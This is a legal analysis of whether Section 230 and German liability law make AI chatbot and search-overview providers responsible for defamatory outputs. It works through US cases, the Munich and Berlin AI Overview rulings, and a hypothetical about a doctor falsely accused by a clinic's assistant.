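Section 230 bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Massachusetts's highest court recently divided this rule into three conditions, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims*. The defendant must run or use an online service, the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else must have provided that information.

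Chatbots that people reach over the internet almost certainly count as an "interactive computer service", as Section 230 requires. Henderson and colleagues note that a model running entirely on the user's own device might not, though its maker could probably fix that by having it contact a server, even just to get the time. A defamation claim plainly treats the company as a publisher. The remaining question is whether the information came from "another" information content provider. The statute defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", one sentence can have several providers, and a company can lose its protection without being the sole author.

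Two 2025 rulings about Missouri state senators show that courts can consider parts of a single post separately under Section 230. Both senators had reposted a message on X that wrongly identified a man in a photograph as the gunman at a Super Bowl parade, and both had added remarks about immigration. The judge held that the statute did not cover the remarks. Goldman agreed, but thought that one senator should have won anyway because his remark, a demand to close the border, was not a false statement about the man. When Section 230 does not apply, the ordinary law does, and a plaintiff faces all the obstacles that Walters met.

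### Neutral tools and material contribution

The word "development" is difficult to interpret because a broad reading would cover a website that corrects its users' spelling, and Section 230 would then protect almost nobody. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, adopted a narrower meaning in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The site matched people who wanted to share a home. It made every subscriber state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and choose preferences on the same subjects from a menu. Fair-housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination.

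The judges held that a website helps to develop unlawful content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com had done so by requiring the answers and using them to decide which listings each subscriber saw. But the site kept its protection for an open comments box, where some subscribers had written bigoted remarks that the site hadn't asked for. The judges contrasted the questionnaire with "neutral tools", such as an ordinary search engine that somebody uses to look for a white roommate.

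In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), the same court applied the test to software that processes users' opinions. A locksmith argued that Yelp was the author of its star ratings. The court disagreed because Yelp had only combined its users' scores.

The defamatory claim about Dr Osei is that she lost her licence after a hearing. Under the material contribution test, the clinic and the developer keep their Section 230 protection only if that claim came from someone else.

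### From quotation to invention

Henderson and colleagues argued in 2023 that whether Section 230 protects a company depends on how its chatbot works, so two companies whose chatbots show the same false sentence could be in different legal positions.

A chatbot might find a patient forum post saying that Dr Osei lost her licence, and display that sentence word for word. Search engines do something similar, and courts have generally protected them. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man searched for his own name on Google and found a snippet in which the words "indecency with a child" ran into the title of his own, unrelated lawsuit, because a legal digest had listed the two cases next to each other. A federal appeals court held that Google was immune because all the text came from the page it linked to.

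Henderson and colleagues would not extend immunity to every verbatim quotation. They think the statute does not cover false context that the software adds, and they doubt it would protect Google's reversed seizure advice. *O'Kroley* is hard to reconcile with this view, since the accusation existed only because of where Google's software had cut the text. A Texas appeals court was stricter in July 2025, in a case that Goldman's roundup describes. A man had reposted news articles about a state legislator under his own headline after learning that they contained errors, and the court refused to find him immune on the limited evidence before it.

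The assistant might instead paraphrase the forum post. If the paraphrase is accurate, the defamatory part still comes from the patient, and the material contribution test seems to favour the companies. If the page had reported that Dr Osei testified at the hearing of a doctor who lost his licence, and the assistant garbled this into an accusation against Dr Osei, the accusation would come from the model. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues that Google should be liable for both kinds of error, because AI Overviews rewrite other people's words with the discretion of a newspaper article, and a company employing human summarizers would be liable for their mistakes. This is a good reason for a legislature to hold Google responsible. It is less convincing as a reading of Section 230, which also protects newspapers' websites from liability for readers'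 comments, though not for what the newspapers contribute themselves.

It is harder to say whether Section 230 applies when a chatbot merges several sources, as Bing did with Jeffery Battle and a man with a nearly identical name. Microsoft could have cited *Kimzey*, since Yelp also combined other people's contributions. But a Yelp rating expresses what users thought, whereas no source had accused Battle of the other man's crime. A closer comparison may be *Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025), in which a federal judge in California refused Section 230 protection to a company that assembled data about people into identity profiles for sale. The judge held that LiveRamp was at least partly responsible for creating the profiles.

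In Dr Osei's actual case, no source contained the accusation. Henderson and colleagues conclude that a model generating new text will not receive immunity for it. They also point out that retrieval can make the company's position worse, because an invented claim beside a link looks as if it came from an authority.

### Training by the developer, hosting by the deployer

A developer's claim to immunity may depend on how it fine-tunes its model. Henderson and colleagues argue that a company looks more like a business writing for its own website when it pays contractors to write sample answers and tells raters what to prefer. Ratings that ordinary users give without direction look more like third-party content. The developer therefore has a better claim to immunity if it leaves the training to the public, which is less safe. In 2016, for example, users quickly taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot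 to produce racist messages.

A developer may not lose Section 230 protection just because its contractors wrote training answers. Under *Roommates.com*, a company loses protection only if it contributes to what makes the output unlawful, and a contractor who writes a careful answer about medical licences has not contributed to a false one that the chatbot later gives. A developer would be more exposed if it trained its model always to give an answer when asked about somebody's misconduct.

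Unlike the developer, the clinic can argue that the accusation came from "another" provider, the company whose model it licenses. Henderson and colleagues think that a site that only hosts other firms' models, as the AI company Hugging Face did with its chat service, probably has immunity even if the models' creators do not. The clinic does more than host, because it writes a system prompt and chooses the sources. Still, an instruction to be friendly and brief adds nothing to the falsehood about Dr Osei, while an instruction to explain why patients should avoid rival doctors would be much closer to the Roommates.com questionnaire.

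If courts accept this argument, the business whose name is on the chatbot could escape a defamation claim while its supplier could not. Courts may well resist that result, especially if the clinic presents the assistant as its own. Google could not use the argument for AI Overviews because it both develops and deploys them.

### What courts have decided about AI features

*The Pipe, Not the Posts*, an August 2026 survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, said that whether Section 230 protects generative AI output is an issue of first impression, meaning no court has yet settled it. The nearest rulings concern other features of online platforms.

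| Ruling | What the software did | Stage | Did Section 230 protect the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forrest v. Meta* (N.D. Cal., 2024) | Adjusted the look of scam advertisements to attract clicks | Motion to dismiss | Not at this stage; a question of fact |
| *Anderson v. TikTok* (3d Cir., 2024) | Recommended a dangerous video to a child | Appeal after dismissal | No |
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (N.D. Cal., 2024) | Moderated content | Motion to dismiss | Yes |
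| *Bouck v. Meta* (N.D. Cal., March 2026) | Wrote text and made images for scam advertisements | Motion to dismiss | Not if the allegations are true |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (N.D. Cal., March 2026) | Promoted scam advertisements to more people | Motion to dismiss | Yes |

*Bouck* is the closest of these to a chatbot case. The claimants had clicked on Facebook and Instagram advertisements for what turned out to be a "pump-and-dump", in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share and sell their own holdings to the people they persuade. The scammers allegedly used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates variations on an advertiser's message with new wording and pictures. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main passages of the opinion. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the false promises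 without the scammers' inspiration, but wrote, "that language is still the creation of Meta". He relied on *Forrest*, which concerned scam advertisements on Facebook that used the image of the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest.

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth*, which arose from the same kind of fraud. Scammers had falsely presented the claimants, who blamed Meta's algorithms for spreading the advertisements, as endorsing investments. Seeborg treated the algorithms as neutral tools because the scammers alone had chosen the false content. The two cases differed in whether Meta's software had allegedly written some of the words.

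Goldman suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that Section 230 covers a model's output only where it copies its sources or its user verbatim. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) drew a similar lesson for advertising, which would hold if other courts follow Seeborg. The reasoning seems to apply more strongly to chatbots, because the scammers wanted an advertisement promising absurd returns and the tool embellished it, whereas the clinic's visitor only asked whether he could see Dr Osei.

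However, *Bouck* has limited authority. It is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and the claimants lost in June for a different reason. A 1998 statute bars many state-law suits over false statements that led people to buy securities. Seeborg held that the statute covered the claims because the claimants had argued that Meta helped to make the false statements. Another federal judge in California dismissed two similar suits on the same ground in July. Goldman calls this pattern the "Ninth Circuit switcheroo", in which the argument that gets a claimant past Section 230 then defeats the claim. The securities statute would not affect Dr Osei or Starbuck, but they face a similar problem. The more they stress that the machine invented the accusation without human help, the harder it becomes to show that a person at the company was at fault.

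Meta argued that it had not known the advertisements were fraudulent because software had reviewed them. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance for that reason. Goldman objects that this passes too quickly over when a machine's screening counts as a company's knowledge. The objection is fair, and Seeborg's remark concerned a claim that Meta had aided a fraud, where the law on knowledge differs from the actual malice rule in *Walters*. But a private figure, who has less to prove, could use the same reasoning against a developer whose filter let an obvious libel through.

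*Anderson v. TikTok* went further than either Meta case. A ten-year-old girl died after TikTok's "For You" page showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to choke themselves. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit in 2022 because other users had made the videos. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, revived it in 2024, reasoning that an algorithm choosing videos for a particular child is the platform's own expressive activity. By that reasoning, a new sentence composed by a chatbot is surely the company's own speech. But the Second and Ninth Circuits had both protected recommendation algorithms in 2019, and *Suddeth* followed the Ninth Circuit. Dr Osei does not need the Third Circuit's view, because her case does not involve a third party's post.

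In *Ryan v. X Corp.*, where the company had used AI to moderate content, the judge found no authority for the idea that using AI removes a platform's immunity. That is right for moderation, because after the *Prodigy* ruling Congress wanted to protect decisions about other people's posts, whether a person or software makes them. A chatbot company might also cite subsection (c)(2), which protects good-faith removal of objectionable material. One of Starbuck's lawyers, writing in the Daily Journal, replies that this provision assumes the platform is moderating content that came from someone else. Even on a generous reading, it would cover a filter's decision to block a sentence, but Dr Osei is complaining about one that got through.

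### The case for immunity, and why companies rarely make it

Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230 together as members of the House of Representatives, both said in 2023 that they oppose extending it to chatbots. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested that year that it doesn't cover AI-generated content, when the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about YouTube's recommendations. He said AI now writes poetry and polemics, which he described as content that "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting" and is therefore unprotected.

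None of this binds a court. Legislators' views decades later are weak evidence of what a statute means. Gorsuch stated his premise to a lawyer only to ask about something else, and said they should assume it was right. The Court then decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

Jess Miers argued in 2023, on the technology site Techdirt, that generative AI deserves Section 230 protection because its output derives from the third-party content it was trained on. Henderson and colleagues accept part of her argument. Some models do reproduce passages of their training text, and models can fall anywhere between a search engine and a "creative engine". If a user pastes in several examples and asks for more of the same, the model may also reuse the user's wording, which makes the service look more like a platform that carries what its users write.

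Starbuck's lawyer expects companies to argue that chatbots merely "remix" what they have read, and replies, following Volokh, that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before, which has never excused anyone from libel. That reply seems decisive for invented accusations. The training data may have contained "Osei", "licence" and "disciplinary hearing", but nobody had joined them into a claim about her. The companies' argument is stronger where the falsehood itself was in the data. A developer who could trace the accusation to a newspaper article, for instance, would have a serious argument, at least if the model had repeated it faithfully.

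A suit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may soon test arguments that rely on the user's prompt. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) reported in March that three teenagers from Tennessee allege xAI's chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into sexual images. A person who supplies a photograph and asks for such an image has contributed far more to the harm than the clinic's visitor did. But the material contribution test does not depend on who contributed most. Grok allegedly made the changes that turned ordinary photographs into illegal ones, and under the statute's words "in part," the user's guilt would not protect xAI.

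Companies sued over their chatbots have seldom argued that Section 230 protects them. OpenAI won *Walters* without relying on it. Google's motion against Starbuck rested on damages, publication and actual malice, as Adams records, though Section 230 might have ended the case at once. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional companions, did not raise it when the family of a teenager who had died sued. An observer of that case told Fortune (2025) that the omission was a kind of recognition that the defence was probably invalid.

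To use Section 230, a company must say that its chatbot's output is somebody else's information, but to claim free-speech rights as a speaker, it must say that the output is its own. *The Pipe, Not the Posts: Part Deux* (2026), from Crowell & Moring, warns that features which generate new content might lose both protections. In August a federal judge in California held that social media feeds were not the platforms' own speech. If another judge refuses Section 230 immunity to the same kind of feature, the platform has neither defence. A company that expects to need the First Amendment may therefore prefer not to deny authorship in its first motion.

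Despite the omission, Google may still be able to raise Section 230 against Starbuck, because a defendant normally lists its defences in its answer to the complaint, which comes after a failed motion to dismiss. The National Law Review says AI companies could still use the statute as an argument in the coordinated California suits against OpenAI, which claim that ChatGPT is a defective product.

### Why claims about design can escape the statute

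Suits over chatbots may also get around Section 230 by claiming that the product is badly designed, since such a claim may not treat its maker as a publisher. The most important recent authority is Massachusetts's suit against Meta, which alleges that Instagram features such as notifications and endless scrolling were built to make young people addicted. On 10 April 2026 the state's highest court let the case proceed. According to Law360's *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit* (2026), the judges reasoned that the alleged harm came from the platform's design and did not depend on the content of the posts. Instagram's users had plainly provided the posts, but the state did not need to prove that any post was unlawful.

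Other courts have reasoned the same way. In 2022, Georgia's highest court allowed a claim that Snapchat's "speed filter", which displays how fast the user is travelling, encouraged reckless driving. A New Mexico judge held in August 2026 that Section 230 does not protect Meta's product design, algorithms and engagement features.

Calling a claim a design claim does not always get it past Section 230, though. *Google likely to dodge US design defect lawsuit aimed at ed-tech tools* (Dinzeo, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal judge said she would probably dismiss a suit claiming that the design of Google's school laptops and educational software exposed children to harmful content. In October 2025 another judge cited Section 230 as a problem for people who had sued Apple for failing to build in software that detects known images of child abuse. In June Meta invoked Section 230 to challenge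 a verdict against it in Los Angeles. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports Meta's claim that the young woman who sued was addicted to other people's content and not to the platform.

One way to sort these cases is to ask whether the company could have met its alleged duty without looking at what users had posted. Snapchat could have removed its speed filter and Meta could limit notifications without reading any messages, but Apple would have had to inspect its customers' pictures. The test is rough, since Meta is right that people scroll only because there is content in the feed, but it explains most of the results.

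Complaints about chatbots can concern design or content. A parent might allege that a companion chatbot discourages users from logging off or has no way to check their age, as the mother did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. That is a complaint about design, and it resembles the Massachusetts claim. Dr Osei's complaint that the assistant had no filter for accusations against doctors is about content, however her lawyer phrases it, because the filter would have to check the text of the answer. She could still reply, as before, that nobody else provided the content. Claimants against social media companies cannot make that reply, so they need the design argument.

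### Less chance of an early exit

Even a company with a good Section 230 argument may now get less from it. Much of the statute's value lies in ending cases before discovery, and until this year companies could hope to appeal immediately if a trial judge refused Section 230 protection. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled out such appeals in *California v. Meta*, reasoning that the statute is a defence against liability and does not confer a right to avoid being sued. Cope (2026) explains the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Techdirt's collection of posts *section 230*, by Masnick and Beadon, includes a fierce objection that early dismissal was the part that mattered, since a small website can go broke defending a case it eventually wins.

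The Massachusetts court had ruled the opposite way on this point in April, allowing Meta's early appeal before rejecting it. So Section 230 now gives less procedural protection in the federal courts of California, where Google, Meta and OpenAI are based, than in the state courts of Massachusetts. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) also describes a growing reluctance among judges to apply the statute at the dismissal stage, including in some cases about generative AI.

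Whether a chatbot's sentence copied a source, garbled it or made it up depends on retrieval logs and training records, which the company holds. If judges treat that as a question of fact, as the court did in *Forrest*, the claimant will usually see those records before the court decides whether Section 230 applies. This matters more for chatbot companies than for a forum with one disputed post.

### Bills to exclude generative AI

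Congress could settle the question with a short amendment to Section 230. In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the defence from claims involving a service's use or provision of generative AI. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Section 230 still had no such exclusion when Crowell & Moring surveyed the law in August 2026.

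Companies can cite the failed bill as a sign that Section 230 already covers AI, since otherwise Congress would have had nothing to exclude. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this inference is possible. But the bill's sponsors presented it as clarifying that the immunity had never applied to AI, and courts rarely draw much from a bill that did not pass.

The bill's breadth is a better reason for hesitation. A search tool that uses a model to find and display one accurate quotation uses generative AI, as does a platform that translates a user's post. If the rule depends on whether AI was involved, both could lose the protection that an older program doing the same job would keep. Henderson and colleagues oppose both blanket immunity and blanket liability, and would have courts examine what the system did with its sources. This is slower and more expensive than applying a bright-line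 rule, and it requires judges to understand retrieval and fine-tuning. But the material contribution test already requires most of this analysis, and *Bouck* and *Suddeth* suggest that a trial judge can do it.

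## How German courts made AI answers the company's own statements

Germany's closest equivalent to Section 230 is Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU regulation. Article 6 exempts a host from liability for material that its users store with it, but the host loses the exemption if it learns that the material is illegal and doesn't remove it quickly. A complaint like the one in *Zeran*, which had no legal effect in the United States, can therefore end a host's protection in Europe. Article 6 also lets national courts order a host to stop or prevent an infringement even when the exemption applies.

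The German cases about AI answers have mostly concerned court orders to stop making a claim. If Dr Osei practised in Germany, her lawyer would probably start by asking a court to forbid the claim about her licence, with a fine for each repetition. She would have to prove fault to get damages, but not to get the order. How easily she gets the order depends on whether the court treats the company as a direct or an indirect interferer.

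### Direct and indirect interferers

The claim comes from section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets owners stop others from interfering with their property. Courts have extended it to protect the reputations of companies and individuals. They use the term *Störer*, or interferer, for the person who must stop.

A direct interferer causes the infringement by its own act, as a newspaper does when it prints a false accusation. It must stop even if it was not at fault. An indirect interferer only contributes to someone else's act, as a forum does when a user posts the accusation. Courts order it to stop only if it neglected checks they could reasonably expect, and the duty to check usually begins with a complaint.

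The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, was even more lenient towards search engines in a 2018 case about Google. A search engine has to act only after a specific complaint alerts it to an infringement that is obvious at first glance. TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a law firm's analysis, gives child pornography as an example. An accusation of fraud will rarely qualify, because someone would have to investigate it first.

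A company loses this leniency if it adopts other people's content as its own, which German lawyers call *Zu-eigen-Machen*. Judges ask whether a reasonable average user, looking at everything on the page, would think the company had taken responsibility for what the content says. The Federal Court of Justice has told them to be cautious about reaching that conclusion.

### The overviews about Verlagshaus24

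The leading ruling on AI answers is LG München I (2026), issued on 28 May 2026 by one of Munich's two regional courts (file number 26 O 869/26). The claimants were a publishing house and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January, somebody searched Google for the publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, together with "Betrugsmasche" (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name.

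The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It then listed supposed tricks, including subscription traps, digital content that customers paid for but never received, and frequent name changes to avoid being traced. It ended with advice, such as not paying unjustified demands. A second search six days later produced an overview that also mentioned surprise bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that customers could not remember.

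Google's software had confused the publishers with unrelated companies, much as Bing had merged Jeffery Battle with a convicted man. The first source listed under both overviews was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still brought up a similar overview. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. The publishers went to court, and the judges forbade Google to repeat most of the accusations, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

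### Why the judges treated the text as Google's own

The judges gave their main reasons in paragraphs 33 to 36 of the judgment. They reasoned that a search engine displays links and short extracts, but this text answered the question with a "Yes", summarised the results in new words, arranged them under headings that none of the sources used and finished with recommendations. They also found that Google had to accept responsibility for the results because it had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google could influence the algorithms behind it. Another chamber of the same court had reasoned similarly about copyright in November 2025, holding in LG München I (2025) that the operators of a language model are liable for infringing outputs unless the user provokes them, and that a simple prompt is not provocation.

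The judges gave most weight to the fact that some of the claims did not appear in any source. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other companies or accused them of constantly changing their names, so those statements could only have come from Google's system.

The point about invention covers hallucinations, whereas the point about wording would cover nearly every answer a chatbot gives, including accurate summaries. Since these overviews had both features, the judges did not need to decide whether new wording alone is enough, but paragraph 81 suggests it may be. Google had argued that some of the accusations, such as ignoring customers' letters, came from complaints on review sites. The judges held that Google had adopted those complaints by turning them into statements that did not appear word for word in the reviews. By contrast, an American judge applying the material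 contribution test would probably protect an accurate paraphrase of a customer's review.

German law also required Google to prove that most of the factual accusations were true, because they were damaging. The judges did not accept reviews by unknown customers as proof. The publishers supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other companies, and Google offered no substantive reply. The judges classed some accusations as opinions, but gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression in opinions that an algorithm had generated.

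The publishers lost on two points. One overview had linked them to a debt-collection agency. The judges did not think working with such an agency was damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, so the publishers had to disprove the claim, and they had not. The publishers had also objected to a statement that they sold subscriptions dishonestly, but the judges found it in neither overview. Readers might have drawn that conclusion, but a court cannot forbid an opinion that readers form for themselves.

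### The search and autocomplete precedents

Google relied on the Federal Court of Justice's 2018 search engine ruling. The court had reasoned that nobody can make sense of the internet without search engines, and that a duty to check every page in advance would threaten their existence. It had also noted that a search engine has no relationship with the people who write the pages, so it cannot easily find out who is right in a dispute.

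The Munich judges accepted this reasoning for links but not for overviews. They wrote that Google can check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it is based on. They also considered overviews not essential, because a list of links already makes the web usable. Google said at the hearing that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but offered no evidence.

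The first answer seems stronger. Comparing a summary with its sources does not prove that the summary is true, but it would have caught the error about Verlagshaus24. Software can do much of the comparison, as it did in Oumi's test.

Google's other precedent, a 2013 Federal Court of Justice ruling on autocomplete suggestions that damaged someone's reputation, is harder to distinguish. The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content because Google's program had produced them by combining earlier users' searches, but it held that Google normally had to act only once it knew of the infringement.

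The Munich judges replied that autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an overview gives an answer. This difference matters because a reader who sees "Verlagshaus24 scam" as a suggestion may wonder whether there is a problem, and then read in the overview that there is. But autocomplete is no more indispensable than an overview, and Google controls the program behind both. Two of the reasons for denying Google the benefit of the search engine rule therefore apply equally to autocomplete, which the higher court treated leniently. If the dispute goes to appeal, Google's best argument is probably that a company may have to act only after a complaint even when the text is its own.

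### Whether the company can wait for a complaint

In paragraph 45 the judges acknowledged that a duty to check a particular statement might arise only after somebody had pointed out that it could be unlawful. They did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's form, and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. But they refused to limit the duty to obvious infringements, since Google could make that comparison in any case.

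Lawyers disagree about how much the judgment changes. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), thinks the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than the ruling on whose statement it was. TCI Rechtsanwälte reads the judgment as rejecting notice-and-takedown for AI answers altogether, and asks how Google is supposed to prevent a falsehood nobody has reported. The safest method would be to stop the AI from making any negative statement about anyone, but then it could not tell a user that an email is probably a phishing attempt.

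TCI's reading fits the judges' conclusion in paragraph 47 that neither the host exemption nor the search engine rule applies to Google. If that reading is right, Dr Osei could sue as soon as the first false answer appeared. If the rule suggested in paragraph 45 prevails, she would have to complain first and could sue only if the company failed to check. That would be close to Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal, although his concerns damages.

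The judges' remaining argument, in paragraph 46, was that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue. They could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the statements. If Google had to act only on obvious infringements, it could have refused to act on an accusation that took some investigation to disprove. This is a convincing reason to drop the requirement that the infringement be obvious, but a weaker reason to hold Google responsible before anybody complains, because a duty to check after every specific complaint would solve the same problem.

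Google also argued that the court should not issue an order, because the overviews had changed before the hearing and there was no longer any risk of repetition. The judges disagreed because Google could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same accusations again, and it had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did.

### Links, quotations and warnings

Google argued that its users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges answered in paragraph 43 that a false statement does not become acceptable because readers could discover the truth by further research. They drew on press law, which protects people who read only the front page. If a headline there makes sense by itself, the publisher is responsible for what it conveys, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges considered an overview equally self-contained. They added that if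 everybody considered overviews unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it.

The judges also remarked that the overviews gave no sign that they might be unreliable, which leaves open whether a warning would have helped. TCI Rechtsanwälte suggest putting a prominent one at the start of each summary. Google's current notice, "AI responses may include mistakes", comes at the end, in grey type smaller than the main text. It is unclear from the judgment whether users saw this notice in January. TCI doubt that the notice is conspicuous enough to restore the rule that a company has to act only after a complaint.

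Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but that court asked what a reader in Riehl's position would have believed. In Germany a warning would matter most to the question of adoption, since it could show that Google was passing on other people's claims without vouching for them. Even a prominent warning would probably help much less with an invented claim, because there is no other person whose claim it could be. The argument about front-page readers also counts against relying on a notice at the end of the text.

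Exact quotation would help Google more. If an overview quoted a sentence from a named website, Google would not have reworded or invented anything, and the target could sue the website. Google would still have chosen the passage, but search engines have always done that. Google would have a good case for being treated as an indirect interferer again.

The quotation would also have to concern the right company. If Google had answered the search for Verlagshaus24 with a passage copied word for word from the law firm's warning, readers would have thought that the warning was about the publishers, a connection no source made. Ordinary search pages also show irrelevant results, so Google could say that users are used to them. Putting "Yes" above the quotation would undermine that defence, because it would turn the passage into an answer to the user's question.

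### Other German rulings

The Munich court was not the first in Germany to consider a false statement produced by software, and German courts have applied different branches of law to such statements.

| Court and date | What the software produced | Branch of law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel, 29 February 2024 | A false notice that a company was about to be struck off the register | Companies' right to protect their reputation | Order to stop |
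| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | An inaccurate AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery | Competition law | Application failed |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | A post by Grok that a campaign group received public money | Personality rights | Interim order to stop |
| Munich I, 28 May 2026 | AI Overviews linking two publishers to scams | Companies' right to protect their reputation | Interim order to stop most of the claims |
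| Berlin II, 1 June 2026 | AI answers listing cheap imitations of branded perfumes | Trade mark and unfair competition law | Application failed |

The Kiel case involved a website rather than a chatbot. The site offered company information that its software gathered from official notices, and the software had wrongly assigned one company a notice that another company was to be struck off for having no assets. The operator said the process was automatic and no human had been involved. The Kiel judges still held the operator liable as a direct interferer, because it had chosen to use the software to answer its customers' queries. Two years later, the Munich judges took the same approach to control in a case where the machine wrote whole paragraphs.

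In Frankfurt, a group of doctors objected to an overview's description of a surgical procedure. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, they argued that the mistake cost them visitors and that Google was abusing its market power. The judges thought that false information in an overview could in principle unlawfully obstruct competitors, but PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that they found this summary "ultimately not false" when read as a whole. They left open whether it was Google's own statement. The doctors had also invoked the EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms, but the judges considered overviews part of Google's search results and not a separate product. That view does not support the Munich court's distinction between overviews and search results, although the Frankfurt judges were interpreting a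 different law.

The Hamburg order is closer to Dr Osei's case because it concerned a chatbot. Grok had written on X that Campact, a political campaign association, was financed with taxpayers' money. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must now ensure that its AI no longer makes the claim. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the judges accepted jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. Campact found the claim because the whole exchange was public on X, so it did not face Starbuck's problem of having to show that somebody else had read the output.

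*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, by Vetrugno, a private law teaching assistant in Milan, describes a trend in these cases, citing Frankfurt, Hamburg, Munich and a ruling by the appeal court in Hamm about a clinic's chatbot. The Federal Court of Justice may review the Hamm ruling. The trend is real for false claims about identifiable organisations, but calling it convergence goes too far, because the Frankfurt judges left open whose statement the overview was, and a Berlin court gave the opposite answer four days after the Munich ruling.

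### Why the Berlin court disagreed

The claimant in LG Berlin II (2026) sold branded perfumes. When users asked Google for "Duftzwillinge", or scent twins, its AI Overviews and AI Mode named cheap imitations of those perfumes and linked to the sellers. The claimant argued that Google was using its trade marks to promote the imitations. EU trade mark law forbids this only if a company uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the judges found that Google had not. They wrote that a normally informed user would recognise the text as a new format for search results and would not expect Google to create content of its own. They also held that Google had no decisive influence on the content of the answers, which depended on what other people had published.

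The second finding is hard to defend. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* rightly objects that the provider picks the model, sets its parameters and decides how to structure and display answers. The Berlin judges had no evidence that Google favoured its advertisers, but a company can shape an answer without having a commercial preference about it.

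The results of the two cases are easier to reconcile than the reasoning. The law firm SKW Schwarz points out in its *KI Flash* (2026) that the Berlin answers largely stayed within what the linked pages said, whereas the Munich overviews added new claims and gave advice. On this view, the further a text departs from its sources and the more it evaluates them, the more likely a court is to treat it as the company's own. The legal questions also differed. Google could be the author of a sentence about perfume without advertising the perfume, so Dr Osei can learn little about a false accusation from a trade mark ruling.

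Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach because it preserves the traditional distinction between content providers and intermediaries. They cite a recent European code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, under which an AI provider is not treated as the author of every output. But a transparency code can be written without settling who is responsible for a libel. Their more serious argument is that liability for every answer would encourage companies to suppress too much. The possibility left open in paragraph 45 would partly address this.

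### How far the Munich ruling goes

The publishers received a provisional order against repetition, not damages. In interim proceedings a claimant only has to make the facts credible, and a sworn statement can be enough. A full trial can still follow unless Google accepts the order as final. The judges did not limit the order to Germany, because other EU countries must generally recognise such decisions.

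*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that Google said on 12 June that it would appeal. Google had one month to take the case to the higher regional court, and TCI Rechtsanwälte wrote that it was not known whether it had done so. Bavaria's official database lists no appeal for this ruling, although it gives the appeal court and file number for the 2025 copyright ruling. The entry may be out of date, so Google may still have appealed in time. No higher court is known to have ruled on the judges' reasoning.

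The judges noted that EU data protection law, which generally takes precedence over national law, did not apply because the publishers were companies. It does protect individuals such as Dr Osei, and Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives them a right to have certain personal data erased. A German court would therefore have to consider that regulation before applying the Munich approach to a false claim about the doctor.

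The ruling also concerned a company that both developed and deployed the AI. The judges held Google responsible because it had introduced the AI and alone controlled the algorithms. In Dr Osei's case, the clinic introduced the assistant, but another company trained the model.

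## When the business that runs the chatbot answers for it

Most businesses that put a chatbot on their website did not train the model behind it. When the chatbot gives a false answer, they can blame the supplier or argue that nobody chose the words. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have both rejected this kind of excuse from a company whose chatbot misled the public, and both did so under existing law. Under the principle lawyers call attribution, a company that speaks to customers through a tool is responsible for what the tool tells them, just as it is responsible for its web pages and, ordinarily, for what its receptionist tells callers.

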